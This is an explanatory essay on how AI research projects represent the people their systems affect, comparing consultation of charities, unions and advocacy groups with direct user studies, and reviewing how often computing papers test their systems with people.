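# Civil-society organisations in place of user studies: how AI research projects represent the people their systems affect

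## Who is affected by an AI system, and who speaks for them

Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often need to know how a system would affect people. They can ask the people affected, or they can ask an organisation that works with them or campaigns for them, such as a charity, an advocacy group or a trade union. Some projects ask only the organisation. Both practices are forms of participatory AI, in which people from outside the development team take part in designing or judging a system. It is easy to confuse the two, partly because researchers use words like "user" and "stakeholder" loosely.

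BIAS, a four-year research project with European Union funding that began in November 2022, set out to build software that helps companies sift job applications without discriminating. *Shifting Paradigms* (Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues, 2025) describes one part of it, a tool that stores past applicants and the company's decision on each. For a new applicant, the tool finds the ten or so most similar past cases, combines the decisions in those cases, giving closer matches more weight, and labels the applicant "Shortlist", "Longlist" or "Negative". A recruiter reads the label and decides what to do next.

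Now suppose the research team wants to know how discrimination looks from the applicant's side, and invites the staff of an anti-discrimination group to a workshop. (BIAS did hold workshops with non-governmental organisations, among many other participants. The anti-discrimination group is an illustration.)

The recruiter is the *end user*, the person who operates the system. The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the system decides or advises about. Both are *affected persons*, a term for anyone whose life an AI system changes. An applicant's children are affected persons too if the family needs the job. The anti-discrimination group is a *civil-society organisation* (CSO), a non-state, non-profit body such as a charity, advocacy group, union or patient association. If the researchers watch recruiters work with the tool or question applicants about it, they are running a *user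 study*, which is research that observes, tests or questions end users or decision subjects themselves. If they ask the group what applicants want instead of asking applicants, the group is a *proxy*, a person or body that researchers consult in place of the affected people.

Official and academic sources make much the same distinction between people who use an AI system and people affected by it. *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines end users as those who use a system for specific purposes, and adds that affected individuals "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes 50 mg of penicillin after software recommends 30 mg. The doctor is the user, and the patient and the patient's caregivers are "stakeholders", people affected by the doctor's decision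 or the software's output.

The distinction matters because recruiters and applicants want different things. Puttick and colleagues conclude from a literature review and their own fieldwork that applicants want a selection process that assesses only what the job requires, treats everyone alike and gives them a chance to show what they can do. HR (human resources) staff and companies want the most capable candidate, and want diversity balanced against the company's existing culture. Attitudes to the technology seem to differ as well. In *Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, Rigotti, Puttick and colleagues (2023) report interviews with 70 HR managers and AI developers, most of whom favoured AI for recruitment and selection. Most of the workers who had answered the project's survey by then took a fairly negative view of AI in the labour market. The two results are not strictly comparable,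 since the survey had only just opened and its question was broader, but they are a good reason not to infer applicants' views from recruiters' answers.

A project can run a user study and still leave out the decision subjects. *Humble AI* is an approach to hiring software in which the tool shows how uncertain its assessment of each candidate is. The "User studies" section of *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) covers one half-day focus group with 30 people, including recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers, but does not list applicants. One participant raised a concern that applicants would share, that a recruiter might mistake the model's uncertainty for a flaw in the candidate. End users can therefore sometimes identify a problem for decision subjects, but it is hard to know whether they identified the most important one without asking an applicant.

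### Expertise, representation and introductions

A research team that approaches a CSO may want any of three things from it, and project documents often run them together.

A research project may consult a civil-society organisation for its staff's expertise. A caseworker at an anti-discrimination group may know the law, the excuses employers usually give, and which complaints come in every month. The value of her answers depends on what she knows, and she doesn't need anyone's mandate to give them.

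It may want the staff to speak for others: would applicants accept a machine that sorts them into three piles? Here the caseworker's answer stands for other people's views, so the team needs some reason to think that she knows those views or has the standing to voice them. (What could count as a reason is a matter for theories of representation.)

A research project may instead ask a civil-society group to introduce it to affected people. The group forwards an invitation to people who have used its services, and they answer for themselves. The group still influences whose evidence the project collects, because people outside its contacts never get the invitation. An organisation that controls which affected people researchers can reach is called a *gatekeeper*.

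In practice, researchers ask for all of these, often from the same partner. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, interviewed five AI researchers about how they found participants, and learned that partner organisations surveyed communities, recommended policy and introduced the researchers to other people. The team also looked at 37 participatory projects and found that organisations were the most common route to participants, used by 22 projects. That count includes universities, employers and crowdsourcing platforms as well as CSOs.

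Accounts of the BIAS project describe participants from civil-society organisations (CSOs) sometimes as experts and sometimes as representatives. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) mentions workshops with "experts from HR, NGOs and AI", which suggests that the people from non-governmental organisations were invited for their knowledge. Leiden University's *eLaw hosts second co-creation workshop of the BIAS project* (2023) describes one such workshop, which CSOs and workers attended alongside HR experts, developers and scholars. In groups of five, they discussed whether fairness in a hiring procedure can be defined, then took the roles of HR practitioners and AI developers to imagine a good design for the tool. These tasks called for expertise and were rather demanding. A progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects,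 calls the CSO participants in the project's wider pool of contacts "representatives". The report's wording leaves unclear whether they represented job applicants or only their own organisations.

The BIAS project's plans, also on CORDIS, provide for at least 225 interviews with "employees and trade union representatives", as a single category. An employee describing her own experience and a union official describing that of the members give different kinds of evidence, and the total doesn't show how much there is of each. BIAS did not rely on organisations alone, since the same plans include a survey of at least 4,000 workers and bring workers and applicants into the workshops.

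Sources disagree somewhat about what CSOs are for. NIST lists affected individuals and communities separately from advocacy groups and CSOs, which it places among bodies that may offer norms or guidance on managing AI risks. That is close to the expertise role. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) goes further and counts "representing affected communities" among civil society's tasks, but warns that civil society needs resources, access to information and channels of influence to do its job. Either description may fit a given organisation. A research team has to know which role it is relying on, because a group with excellent lawyers may have very little contact with applicants.

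Researchers also use proxies other than CSOs. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes projects in which educators played the part of children, or actors trained as patients helped researchers explore what caregivers might need from a health-counselling bot. One person interviewed for the paper relied on policymakers to summarise what affected users were saying. Another consulted colleagues at a technology company who shared a demographic background with the intended users, but acknowledged that these colleagues might be unusual in other ways. CSO staff are probably better placed than an actor or a colleague to represent affected people, because they meet them through their work, but they are still proxies if nobody asks the affected people themselves.

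A project can consult both civil-society organisations and the people its system affects. In July 2026 more than 25 people met in Berlin to discuss AI in recruitment, and WIDE+'s *Jobseekers and recruiters came together to tackle barriers to non-discriminative AI-assisted hiring* (2026) lists both civil-society representatives and job seekers among them, along with employers, recruiters and developers. When both groups take part, researchers can at least compare what they say, if someone records who said what.

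### How much say participants have

People can take part in a project and still have almost no influence over it. Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions of participation, from design research to democratic theory, to build a scale with four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own. The middle column below gives their account of each mode, and the right-hand column applies it to the hiring tool.

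| Mode | What participants do | An example in hiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consult | State preferences, for instance by ranking policies | Applicants rank five ways of explaining a rejection |
| Include | Deliberate about options that the team has already defined | Applicants and recruiters debate whether the tool should give a label or a ranked list |
| Collaborate | Help create candidate designs, from which a choice follows | Applicants and developers draft rival lists of the facts the tool may use |
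| Own | Shape the procedure and decide the outcome | A job seekers' association sets the research question and decides what the team builds |

A project can be at different points on the scale for different aspects of participation. Delgado and colleagues apply the modes to four questions: why participation is needed, what is open to participants' input, who is involved, and what form participation takes. A team might let applicants co-design the screen that explains a rejection (collaborate) but give them no say in whether the company should automate rejections. Most of the 80 papers they examined are closer to the "consult" end. Delgado and colleagues want teams to state how much decision-making power participants will get, but they don't insist that every project aim for ownership.

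The scale measures how much say participants have but not who they are, which is a limitation when organisations stand in for people. The director of an anti-discrimination group could co-own a project, choosing its questions and approving its results, without any applicant taking part. A survey of 4,000 workers is at the bottom of the scale, even though it reaches the workers themselves. Anyone judging a project therefore has to ask both who has influence and how much, and a good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to the other.

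### Core steps and add-ons

A *core step* is a stage that the project cannot skip and whose result can change what the team builds. An *add-on* is a stage that the team can skip, or that comes too late to change anything.

The BIAS tool has an unusually clear core step, and it belongs to the end users. To find similar past cases, the software has to compute how alike two applicants are. Puttick and colleagues give the formula as a weighted sum:

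S(X, Y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the similarity of applicants X and Y on one feature, such as level of education, and each w is the weight of that feature. The baseline weights came from a survey of HR staff at the partner company. The tool cannot run without weights, and different survey answers would have produced a different tool. HR staff rated university name, district, foreign language and employment status highly. Puttick and colleagues acknowledge that these features could reintroduce discrimination because they may reveal legally protected characteristics. An anti-discrimination group might well have argued for giving "district" no weight, and its advice would have had the most influence before the team fixed the weights.

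The BIAS workshops are harder to classify because it is unclear whether affected people influenced the design. Participants worried that statistical models treat unusual candidates as noise. The tool has a certainty measure that appears to address this worry. It falls as the retrieved past cases get less similar to the new applicant, so that a recruiter can look again at an unusual person instead of rejecting them by default. Puttick and colleagues attribute the worry only to "participants", so it could have come from an applicant, a CSO or a recruiter. It is also unclear whether the team would have added the measure anyway.

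The focus group in *Humble AI in the real-world* took place after the team had a design to show. A comment about uncertainty led to a suggestion that revisions "could remove this distinction" between the two lists of candidates. However good the comment was, the session changed the tool only if the team made that revision.

### Before AI: the trade unions

The idea that organisations can speak for the people a computer system affects is older than most AI research on the subject. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, trace participatory approaches in computing partly to participatory design, which arose in Scandinavia in the 1970s. Labour unions drove it at first because they wanted a say in how computers came into the workplace. It was a political position as well as a method, holding that workers' knowledge of their own jobs gave them a claim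 to help decide how those jobs would change. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues that participatory design has since drifted towards improving products and often attends to users at the expense of everyone else a system affects.

Trade union officials have a claim to speak for workers because workers join the union and pay for it. Members also elect the officers, directly or through delegates, and can replace those who misjudge what they want. Anyone who doubts the officers' account can ask the members. A union can also bargain with the employer and, as a last resort, call a strike, so the employer has a reason to listen even without goodwill.

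Many present-day civil-society organisations give the people they speak for little say in who runs them. A charity's trustees often choose their own successors, its money may come from foundations or governments, and the people it helps have no vote. A job applicant who thinks an anti-discrimination group has misdescribed applicants can complain, but usually can't vote anybody out. Staff who have handled hundreds of complaints may still know more about discrimination in hiring than any one applicant does, but their claim to speak for applicants needs some support other than an election. Unions and some patient associations are exceptions, because their members elect the leaders.

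Even a union would be an awkward representative for applicants affected by the hiring tool. In the workplaces where participatory design began, the person whose job the computer changed often had to operate it too, and could belong to the union that negotiated over it. A job applicant doesn't operate the hiring tool, doesn't yet work for the company, and usually has no membership in common with the other applicants. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 people who run participatory projects, and the interviewees frequently reported that people affected by a system were harder to engage than its end users. To find participants, the interviewees relied heavily on existing relationships with organisations or communities; one called it "crucial" to have "a trusted partner, a convener".

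## How often computing research studies users, and why the study is usually optional

A project that finds applicants hard to reach can ask an organisation about them. It can also leave people out and test its software on stored data, as much computing research does. Published estimates of the share of papers with some kind of human study range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the field and on how the researchers counted.

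### Explainable AI: 0.7% or 54%?

The lowest estimate concerns *explainable AI*, research on methods that show people why a model produced a particular output. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase suggesting tests with people, such as "user feedback". The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported a human study, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

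The figure is somewhat uncertain because the team read only 253 papers. It counted the other 18,001 as having no human study because their titles and abstracts lacked any phrase from a narrow list. Each phrase consists of "human", "user" or a close variant, followed almost immediately by one of seven terms: experiment, test, trial, evaluate, validate, feedback or interview. The list omits "participants" and "user study", the usual name for such research.

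Papers that such a search would miss are easy to find. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 200 people, and its abstract includes the phrase "user study", but that is not enough to pass the second search. That search would also miss an experiment with professional fraud analysts, described below, because its abstract has none of the qualifying phrases.

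Suh and colleagues pointed out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. An error of that size or larger looks likely to methodologists when they compare other counts with theirs.

 

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers that included user studies, nearly five times the 128. The two teams may have covered different databases and years, so the ratio proves little.

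A different method also gives a higher share. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a large language model (LLM) answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 11% of the papers included a user study. The team answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model 88% of the time, but the check was small, so the true figure could be several points away. An older review of 300 papers from top AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated with users. For explainability research at the main AI conferences, somewhere between 10 and 20% is probably a better guess than 0.7%, though even that range is low for a field that aims to help people understand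 something.

The 128 papers are also 54% of the 237 that the team judged on topic. Suh and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the papers claiming human explainability never test the claim. That conclusion is a little strong, because a phrase like "human feedback" in an abstract isn't always a claim about explanations. Some of the 109 papers without a study trained a model on data from people or compared its output with human labels. Others did claim explainability but gave a poor reason for not testing it, such as that the method was explainable by design.

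Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed had serious faults. Many lacked a baseline for comparison, or a placebo explanation (a meaningless one, used to test whether people respond to the content or merely to being given an explanation). In most, the participants and setting were also very different from the real users and the real setting. Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots or doctors. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

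### Counts from other fields

Researchers elsewhere in computing involve people far more often. In *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, Besançon and Isenberg (2026) checked every paper from two years of IEEE VIS, a leading conference on data visualisation, and found that about three quarters had human participants. They also cite earlier counts for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where approximately 90% of papers include a study or evaluation. At the original Vis conference, the share of papers with human participants was 10 to 30% in its early years and did not pass 50% until 2012.

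User studies are somewhat less common in visualisation research that involves language models. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* reviews 48 papers. About half had a user evaluation, with 13.8 participants on average, and only three of those evaluations included novices.

 

Language research looks more like explainable AI. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) looked at 31 papers on personalisation (software that adapts its answers to the individual) from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Only two had studied real end users. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, Eicher and da Silva (2026) reviewed studies of software that analyses students' written comments on teaching. The researchers at least demonstrated usable output in 61.3% of the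 studies, but the intended users evaluated it in only 11.6%.

| Research counted | Source | Share involving people | What qualified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable AI, Scopus search | Suh and colleagues | 128 of 18,254 (0.7%) | A human study, in papers that passed a phrase search |
| Explainable AI, three conferences, 2023–2024 | Moshkovitz and colleagues | 11% of 617 | A user study, as coded by an LLM |
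| Personalisation, ACL 2025 | Balepur and colleagues | 2 of 31 (6%) | A study with real end users |
| Analysis of teaching comments, 2015–2026 | Eicher and da Silva | 49 of 421 (11.6%) | Evaluation by intended users, or stronger evidence |
| Visualisation with LLMs | *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) | 25 of 48 (52%) | A user evaluation |
| IEEE VIS, 2024–2025 | Besançon and Isenberg | 189 of 255 (74.1%) | Any data or feedback from people other than the authors |

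The rows are only roughly comparable because their definitions differ. Besançon and Isenberg would count a paper in which one outside expert commented on a prototype, while Balepur and colleagues would not count a study with people who stood in for end users. But definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 6% and 74%.

An earlier sample suggests the pattern in language research is not new. Kann, Dudy and McCarthy (2022), in *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research*, drew 30 papers at random from the more human-oriented sessions of EMNLP 2021, a large conference on natural language processing (NLP). Three engaged with users, but only to evaluate a finished system, and two others started from something users needed.

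### Companies and the people who don't use the product

Papers show only part of how often users are studied, since many of the systems people encounter come from companies. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners, most of whom answered about one specific system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Most respondents (58%) had involved end users. Of all respondents, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, a group that includes decision subjects, but only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public.

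Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. However, so few teams involved non-users that the test could have missed a modest effect. The percentages are also approximate, because most respondents came from a paid survey platform.

Money seems to explain much of this. Understanding stakeholders' needs was the most common motive for involving anyone (58%), and interviewees linked it to selling the product. Only 11% wanted to give some agency to the people the system affects. Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what participants might tell them, and one worry was that "we're going to get answers we don't want".

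Without an advocacy group's account, a research team may have no account of how its system affects rejected job applicants. This is a reason to consult such organisations, but it also means that the team will often have no evidence from applicants with which to check what the organisation says.

### Why teams can skip the study

The main reason user studies are usually optional is probably that reviewers accept benchmark results instead. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, and in much of AI research it is the standard way to show progress. A team that beats earlier scores has a publishable result without studying any users.

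Balepur and colleagues tested their own system, MyScholarQA, with both simulated and real users. The system writes literature reports tailored to a researcher's interests. In the simulated test, an LLM judged the output, and the system beat every competitor on three of five measures of report quality. The team then interviewed 21 people for 90 minutes each while they used the system. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they saw, but they exposed nine kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. When the team used LLM judges to predict the participants' ratings, the judges never did better than always guessing the most common rating.

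The most popular automatic measure in explainable AI is *faithfulness*, how closely an explanation matches what the model relied on. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that researchers claimed to test it in 56% of papers, five times the share with user studies. Baer and colleagues examined whether faithfulness helps people. They showed participants charts with highlighted regions that supposedly explained a simulated AI's decisions, and varied how much the highlights overlapped with the region that mattered (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%). After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's decision in 20 more. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but there was no further drop between 70% and 55%, and no clear difference between 85% and 100%. Even with perfect explanations, only some people predicted well above chance. Faithfulness appears to matter up to a point, but a small reported gain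 in it may make no difference to the reader of the explanation.

Publication deadlines also discourage user studies. Kann and colleagues observe that NLP papers need few resources to produce, because data and code already exist, and that hiring committees often reward quantity. The most prolific first author they looked at published 16 papers in 2021. At a conservative estimate of one week per paper, writing them would take nearly a third of the year. Nobody can run 16 careful user studies in a year, so a researcher under this pressure has good reason to pick questions that need none, which Kann and colleagues call "quick research questions".

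User studies take time and money to recruit for, and they take up participants' time as well. The MyScholarQA interviews alone took more than 30 hours, before any analysis. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recall that the fraud analysts in their group's study had to leave their regular work to take part, which caused many logistical problems. Decision subjects can be even harder to recruit, because an employer can make its recruiters available to researchers but has no such control over the applicants it rejected.

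Developers may be tempted to test their tools on easier substitutes for the intended users. After Suh and colleagues presented their results, a researcher in disability studies told them that developers often test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds. Blindfolded people lack blind people's experience of getting around without sight, so the test may make a tool seem more or less useful than it is. Suh and colleagues don't accept the difficulty of user studies as an excuse for skipping them. They point out that benchmark datasets also took a long time to collect and contain human biases, but researchers use them anyway.

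Ethics review is a fairly weak explanation for the lack of user studies in other computing research. A committee can add weeks to a project, and its requests are often inconsistent. But Besançon and Isenberg note that studies in visualisation and human-computer interaction rarely carry more than minimal risk, and that some countries give them blanket approval. Only 26 of the 189 VIS papers with participants reported both ethics approval and informed consent, although the publisher requires authors to report on both or explain their absence. Missing statements don't show that the approval was missing. If three quarters of visualisation papers involve people, review boards are probably not what stops researchers in other fields. Review may matter more when the affected people are, for example, victims of abuse, because an interview can harm them and a committee has good reason to go slowly.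 A team in a hurry might then prefer to interview a charity's staff.

Grant plans can add to the problem by putting evaluation last. A team can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, but if the software is six months late, the evaluation gets shortened, and by then the staff who could change the design may have left. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in funded research. Kallina and colleagues found a similar order in companies, where eight of ten interviewees said that most involvement of outsiders came at later stages. None described working out the system's purpose with end users or other affected people. A late study can still improve a screen or a label, but it comes too late to ask whether anyone needed the system.

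### The fraud analysts

An experiment on online shopping shows what a team can learn by testing with the right people under the right conditions. A large online merchant used a model to score each purchase's fraud risk from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved purchases with low scores and declined those with high scores, and human analysts reviewed most of the rest. Many researchers would expect the analysts to find it easier to decide with an explanation of the score, such as a list of the six features that influenced it most.

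In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts and reported that the explanations made them more accurate. Unlike in the analysts' real job, half of the purchases in the test were fraudulent, analysts could only accept or reject each one, and every mistake counted the same whatever the purchase was worth.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and measured the merchant's losses. By their estimates, approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, because the merchant loses the goods, refunds the card's owner and may attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate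 purchase costs 0.8 times its value. That is a 50% chance of losing the sale, plus a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future business is worth three times the sale (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). The share of possible revenue that the merchant loses is then

loss = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) ÷ (4 × L)

where B is the value of legitimate purchases blocked, F the value of frauds approved, and L the value of all legitimate purchases. (The 4 is the sale itself plus the future business.)

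With only the details of the purchase, analysts took 79 seconds on average, counting a ten-minute penalty for each case they passed on, and lost 9.5% of possible revenue. Adding the model's score cut the time to 51 seconds. The loss fell only to 8.9%, because the score mainly reduced false alarms, which are the cheaper mistake. Adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Losses under the three explanation methods ranged from 9.7% to 11.6%, and two of the methods slowed the analysts significantly, by about 14 and 16 seconds. Explanations built from randomly chosen features did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts felt surer of their decisions with the real explanations, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading.

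The experiment had only three analysts, although they were all the analysts available for that job. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results, since the analysts saw the random explanations near the end, when they had had time to learn to ignore them. The experiment shows that the benefit reported in 2021 depended on how the researchers had set up the test, but not that explanations never help.

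All the participants were analysts, the system's end users. The shoppers were the decision subjects, and they appear in the formula only as revenue at risk. Amarasinghe and colleagues set the formula's values, including the chance that a wrongly blocked customer never returns, by analysing data and consulting the analysts, who in a small way served as proxies for the customers.

### When a paper can do without a study

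Some research doesn't need to study users. A mathematical proof about an explanation method is correct or not, whoever reads it. Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism at methods that claim to be useful to people, and exempt research that examines the inner workings of models for scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for explanations that serve scientific discovery, because experts can check the discovery directly.

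Waiting to run a user study can also be sensible, since a team with ten rough ideas would waste participants' time by testing them all. Chen and Talwalkar recommend narrowing the field with cheaper tests first. In one of their tests, a small machine-learning model replaces the participant. It receives the information a person would see and uses it to predict the right answer. If the model does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation may contain little useful information for the task. For fraud detection, this test matched the disappointing result from the analysts. Chen and Talwalkar still don't want it to replace user studies, because the simulation doesn't imitate how people decide.

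A bad study can be worse than none, because readers trust it more than a benchmark. The 2021 fraud experiment is an example, even though it was better than most and used real professionals and real transactions. In another experiment that Chen and Talwalkar describe, participants matched documents as a stand-in for choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions. A team that can run only an opinion survey might do better to skip it and claim less.

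How much a paper can show without a user study depends on what it claims about people. Researchers can in principle settle by computation whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. But if a paper claims that the explanation helps recruiters notice unfair rejections, an automatic score can support the claim only if somebody has checked that the score predicts how recruiters perform, which is roughly what Moshkovitz and colleagues propose for explainability research. And if a paper claims that applicants will find the process fairer, even an excellent study of recruiters doesn't test that claim.

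Leaving out a user study is easy to defend in work presented as theory or early methods, but not if the paper's introduction promises benefits to patients or job seekers. Suh and colleagues found authors who treated an explanation as obviously clear because it was short or used ordinary language, but even short texts in a reader's own language can be quite confusing.

### Where user testing is required

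Suh and colleagues compare explainable AI with medicine, where a company would not sell a new drug without clinical trials, however convincing the biology. Medical devices are a closer comparison, because regulators specifically examine whether people can use them safely.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects makers of many medical devices to submit usability test results before they can sell the device, mainly where a mistake in use could cause serious harm. Its 2016 guidance recommends testing the finished design under realistic conditions, with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Participants should resemble the real users, and the maker's own employees should not normally take part. If nurses keep setting a pump to the wrong dose, the maker has to change the design and test again, or show that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further.

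The comparison has limits. A university lab can publish a paper about a prototype pump without any such test, so the rule corresponds more to putting an AI system into use than to writing about one. Usability testing also covers the people who operate the device, who for a hospital pump are nurses. Evidence about the effect on patients has to come from other sources, such as clinical studies.

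## Deciding what to ask organisations and what to ask affected people

Even a team that wants to study applicants or patients directly can't ask them everything, and there are some questions they couldn't answer. The team has to decide which questions to ask an organisation instead. Judging by Delgado and colleagues' account of participatory AI projects, many researchers seem to have based this choice on money, deadlines and convenience.

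### How researchers came to use proxies

Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI conferences for papers that had used participatory methods to design an AI system, and kept 80. They then invited 23 of the authors to an interview, and 12 accepted. All of these researchers had deliberately involved other people, so the sample probably shows better participation than is typical.

Even in these 80 projects, research teams made most of the decisions themselves. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of them, often based on assumptions about a person's or group's background. Six projects built relationships with a community and chose participants through those relationships, and three kept community members involved from start to finish. Of the 68 projects that asked participants for their preferences or values, 57 met them only once. Participants had some say over the user interface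 in every project, but they had a say over the model itself in only eight, and no project let them decide against using AI.

Some teams used human stand-ins, such as the teachers, actors and policymakers described earlier. In a project for Finland's rescue services, workshop participants had to imagine a customer's point of view as well as a rescue worker's. Other teams put specialists in user experience or human-computer interaction between the participants and the engineers. These specialists helped decide whom to invite and how to involve them. One AI researcher said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". Elsewhere, the proxy was a model. The team trained it on a series of choices people had made, and it then voted on later cases in their place.

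The paper cites ten examples of human stand-ins but gives no total, so it doesn't show how common they are. It also has no separate category for charities or unions, whose staff fit best among the stand-ins.

The interviewees' reasons were mostly practical. Companies judged projects by targets set at the top, and universities wanted quick publications. One interviewee in child welfare said children can't legally make decisions. Another, who had built a system for allocating resources, said nobody could vote on allocations "100 times a day". The same interviewee admitted that the team had started with "the people we could easily contact" and had left out the people it most wanted to benefit. Some interviewees also doubted that participants understood AI well enough to discuss it. Delgado and colleagues think researchers should therefore explain the technology before asking for opinions.

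Each kind of proxy carries a risk. A stand-in may share a job or a background with affected people and still misjudge what they want, because people in the same group differ. A specialist who runs the sessions may give some people's views too much weight and miss others. A model of people's preferences goes out of date as their views change. In one resource-allocation project, participants first wanted resources near their own homes, but as they compared options they began to wonder whether poverty and income should count too. An organisation's knowledge can also become outdated, for instance if a charity last surveyed its clients before employers began to use AI.

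These risks are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them. Delgado and colleagues interviewed only researchers and didn't compare proxies' answers with those of the people they stood in for, which is the only way to learn how often proxies are wrong.

Later critics focus more on timing and power. Bondre, in an essay published by the Technical University of Munich, argues that projects that recruit whoever is easiest to reach end up with educated people who are comfortable with technology, then claim to speak for everyone else. She also objects that researchers often consult people only after settling what the problem is, when "don't build this" is no longer a possible answer. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site based partly on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, adds that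 participants' influence tends to end at launch, although the system keeps changing. These criticisms also apply to consulting organisations. For example, a charity that advised on a prototype in 2025 hasn't approved the version that employers use in 2027.

### Good and bad reasons to ask an organisation

The most serious reason to ask organisations instead of affected people is that an interview can harm the person interviewed. Someone who has suffered abuse or discrimination may relive it while describing it to a researcher. A caseworker can describe many such experiences without anybody having to repeat their own, which works well if the team needs to know what usually happens. The risk of harm is a weaker reason to keep affected people out of the project altogether. Some of them want to be heard, and a team that excludes them for their own protection has made that choice without asking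 them. Many questions, such as whether a button is clear, are also fairly harmless because people can answer them without describing what happened to them. For harder interviews, the team can reduce the risk with trained interviewers, a right to stop at any point and support afterwards.

Organisations also have access to people whom researchers can't find, and they may have the trust of people who would never answer an email from a university. These are good reasons to ask for an introduction, but they don't show that staff should answer in people's place. Some affected people may not trust an organisation either. A migrant worker without papers, for example, may avoid even a friendly office if it keeps files. An organisation can also lose its clients' trust by introducing them to a project that goes badly, so it may reasonably refuse to introduce them.

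Knowledge across many cases is, I think it is fair to say, where organisations have most to offer that individuals lack.

 

A rejected applicant rarely learns who got the job, so they can't easily tell discrimination from bad luck. A caseworker who has seen forty rejections by the same employer may notice that the older applicants never reach an interview. Sometimes researchers can only ask an organisation, because the affected people are dead. Bondre describes a project on feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender, in which researchers designed datasets and models with activists who record such killings. However, an organisation's knowledge covers only the cases that reached it, and its staff may remember the most shocking ones best.

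Organisations can defend interests that people have as a group. Suppose a hiring tool offers a faster decision to applicants who hand over their social media accounts. Each applicant might sensibly accept. Once most do, employers may suspect the others of hiding something, and applicants can no longer refuse freely. A survey of individual applicants could find a large majority in favour of an offer that leaves them all worse off, whereas an organisation can object to the offer being made at all. But groups have internal conflicts, and organisations have interests of their own. A union may prefer that companies promote its existing members, which is bad for applicants from outside. The OECD essay makes a similar point about communities, where gender, age and ethnicity affect who takes part and whose opinion counts.

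Meeting three members of an organisation's staff is also much cheaper than finding, paying and interviewing 30 applicants. In the Malawi project described in the OECD essay, travel, translation and payments to participants exceeded a typical AI development budget. But if the project doesn't pay the organisation, part of the saving may be staff time that the organisation pays for instead. The essay also argues that skipping participation risks a system that people reject or don't use. That seems likely, but the essay gives no figures, and a small project may not have the money. It can then ask an organisation and limit its claims to what the organisation could know.

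### Sorting the questions

An organisation can answer from its files, its staff's training and its dealings with employers or authorities. It can't observe what an applicant does on opening a rejection email at home. For a hiring tool, the questions might divide like this:

| Question | Whom to ask | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which kinds of unfair rejection keep recurring? | Organisation | Interviews with caseworkers, anonymised case summaries |
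| Which laws apply, and how do employers get round them? | Organisation with legal staff | Review of the planned design |
| Should anyone build the tool? | Organisation | Meeting before the team fixes the design |
| Do applicants understand the label "Longlist"? | Applicants | Ask them to explain it in their own words |
| Do they change their CVs, or withdraw, when software reads them? | Applicants | Observation or an experiment |
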